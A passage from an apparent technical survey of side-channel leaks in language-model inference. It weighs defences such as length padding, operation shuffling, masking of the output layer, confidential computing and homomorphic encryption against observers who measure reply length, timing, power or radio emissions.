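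Their observer also knew the size of each reply in bytes, so the operator would have to pad the text as well. This padding would add 67% for Tower and 108% for the other two models, which also translate into Hindi. They did not measure how far padding would reduce the observer's success.

They describe the padding as a delay to the faster replies. The delay can mislead someone watching network traffic, but a trace of the hardware would show that decoding had stopped before the server sent the reply. To hide the length from a probe or an antenna, the server has to keep running decode steps and discard the extra tokens. Those steps use energy and take up a place in the batch that could have gone to another customer's request.

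A partial version adds less overhead but hides less. The options compare as follows for an observer who sees one reply, in the invented example where kind A replies average 40 tokens and kind B replies average 60.

| Padding | Extra tokens on average | Observer's success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 89% |
| Up to the next multiple of 20 | 20% | About 75% |
| A random number between 0 and 40 | 40% | About 74% |
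| Always to 80 tokens | 60% | About 50% |

Rounding up to multiples of 20 protects about as well as random padding while adding half as much padding. Both become much weaker when the observer sees several replies of the same kind. With rounding, about half the A replies have 40 tokens and about half the B replies have 80, and each length is rare in the other kind. Ten replies would therefore almost always reveal whether they are A or B. Padding every reply to 80 tokens avoids this, except for the few B replies that are longer than 80.

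Asking the model to write replies of equal length requires only a small change to the prompt, but the results are mixed. Zhang and colleagues changed the instruction "Provide an explanation" to "Provide a 60-word explanation" in three classification tasks that leaked particularly strongly. With GPT-4o, the observer's average precision fell from 88.2% to 61.9%. With Gemma 2 9B, it rose from 79.3% to 80.3%. An operator would therefore have to test the instruction on the model in use. For models that don't respond to it, the researchers suggest using worked examples that counteract the model's tendency.

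They also suggest designing the vocabulary so that all languages need a similar number of tokens. This would reduce the leak without padding, but it usually requires retraining the model from scratch. They leave open how it would affect output quality.

### Randomised order and masking

Fu and colleagues showed with their test board that fixing the number and order of operations doesn't hide the values inside them. Two methods from cryptography target this kind of leak, but none of the studies in the table tested either on a language model.

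Shuffling operations into a random order makes it harder to match a moment in the trace to a particular calculation. Alhalawani and colleagues suggest shuffling the dot products that give the tokens' scores in the output layer. This may not be enough, because the dot products all use the same hidden state, whose pattern could recur whatever order they run in. Shuffling the 2,048 multiplications within each dot product would disturb such a pattern more, but would also interfere with the fast instructions that process many neighbouring numbers at once.

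Averaging a recording over time can undo part of the effect of changes in execution order. On the Jetson, the order in which groups of threads ran already varied slightly between recordings. Horvath and colleagues found that averaging each recording over three to five clock cycles made the leak clearer, probably because it combined signals that this variation had spread out. Deliberate shuffling would spread the signals over a much longer period, so the attacker would need more recordings.

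Masking splits a secret number into random parts and calculates with the parts separately. The output layer is suitable for this because it is a single matrix multiplication. If r is a fresh random list of numbers for each token, then

W·h = W·r + W·(h − r)

and the processor never has to multiply the matrix by the hidden state itself. If the random numbers cover a large enough range, neither part alone reveals much about h. The multiplication takes up to twice as much work, which on the Raspberry Pi could lengthen the output layer from 22.5 ms to about 45 ms. Large random numbers would also make the software's rounding to 8-bit integers less accurate.

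Masking the rest of the model is harder because attention and the rescaling between layers aren't simple multiplications, so the two parts can't pass through them independently. The software also has to add the two lists of scores before choosing a token, and the sum may leak.

Cryptographers can attack masking by combining measurements taken as a chip processes the different parts of a masked value. Horvath and colleagues adapted this technique to unmasked networks by combining several results that depended on the same weight. With three such results, they identified one weight on the Jetson after about 10,000 recordings. An attacker who sees each reply only once would have far less data to combine.

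Other defences limit how often an observer can repeat a measurement. Fu and colleagues advise operators to protect a saved recurrent state as strictly as the prompt that produced it, and to clear or recompute it at the end of a session. Without access to the saved state, an observer couldn't repeat the measurement as often as the researchers' attack on the graphics card required.

For whole models, Chaudhuri and colleagues propose preparing several versions with similar abilities but different architectures and choosing one at random for each inference. They did not test this either. The operator would have to keep all the versions available, and an attacker who obtained them could add each one to the profile.

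### Encrypted memory and trusted execution

Confidential computing protects a customer's data from other programs and from the machine's operator by running the customer's program in a trusted execution environment, which the hardware isolates from the rest of the system. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares several designs. AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key. The confidential mode of Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to the graphics card's memory and calculations, but relies on a protected main processor for the rest of the system.

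Encryption hides numbers while they are in memory or on their way to it. The processor has to decrypt them before it can multiply them, and its transistors then switch according to the decrypted values. The model also runs through the same layers once for every decode step. A probe, an antenna or a power meter would therefore still pick up signals that depend on the computation, perhaps with some noise from the encryption circuits. None of the experiments in the table measured a chip in confidential mode, so the size of any difference in the signals is unknown.

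The extra work changes the timing. Forough and colleagues cite an overhead of 4 to 8% for the H100's confidential mode under particular workloads. If all of that overhead lengthened the decode steps, an observer who had profiled the card in normal mode would overestimate the length of a 1,000-token reply by 40 to 80 tokens. The observer could avoid this error by profiling a card in confidential mode.

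The survey defines side-channel resistance as protection against leaks through timing, caches, the bus, page faults and related signals, a definition that omits power and radio emissions. Forough and colleagues consider even leaks through memory accesses an unsolved problem for language models. Token generation produces a regular sequence of accesses that another customer on the same machine may be able to observe, and they found no systematic study of how much this reveals inside a trusted execution environment. Nvidia's advice to disable telemetry for confidential computing implies that the protected mode alone doesn't make power readings harmless.

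Customers can use remote attestation to check that the expected code is running on genuine, protected hardware before they send any data. Attestation can't detect an antenna in the room or a coil around the supply cable.

Fully homomorphic encryption would go further, because it lets a processor calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The plain values would never reach the chip, so they couldn't affect its power use, although an observer could still measure how long the work takes. But Forough and colleagues put the overhead of such cryptographic methods at two to four orders of magnitude, which would lengthen a 25 ms decode step to between 2.5 seconds and more than four minutes.
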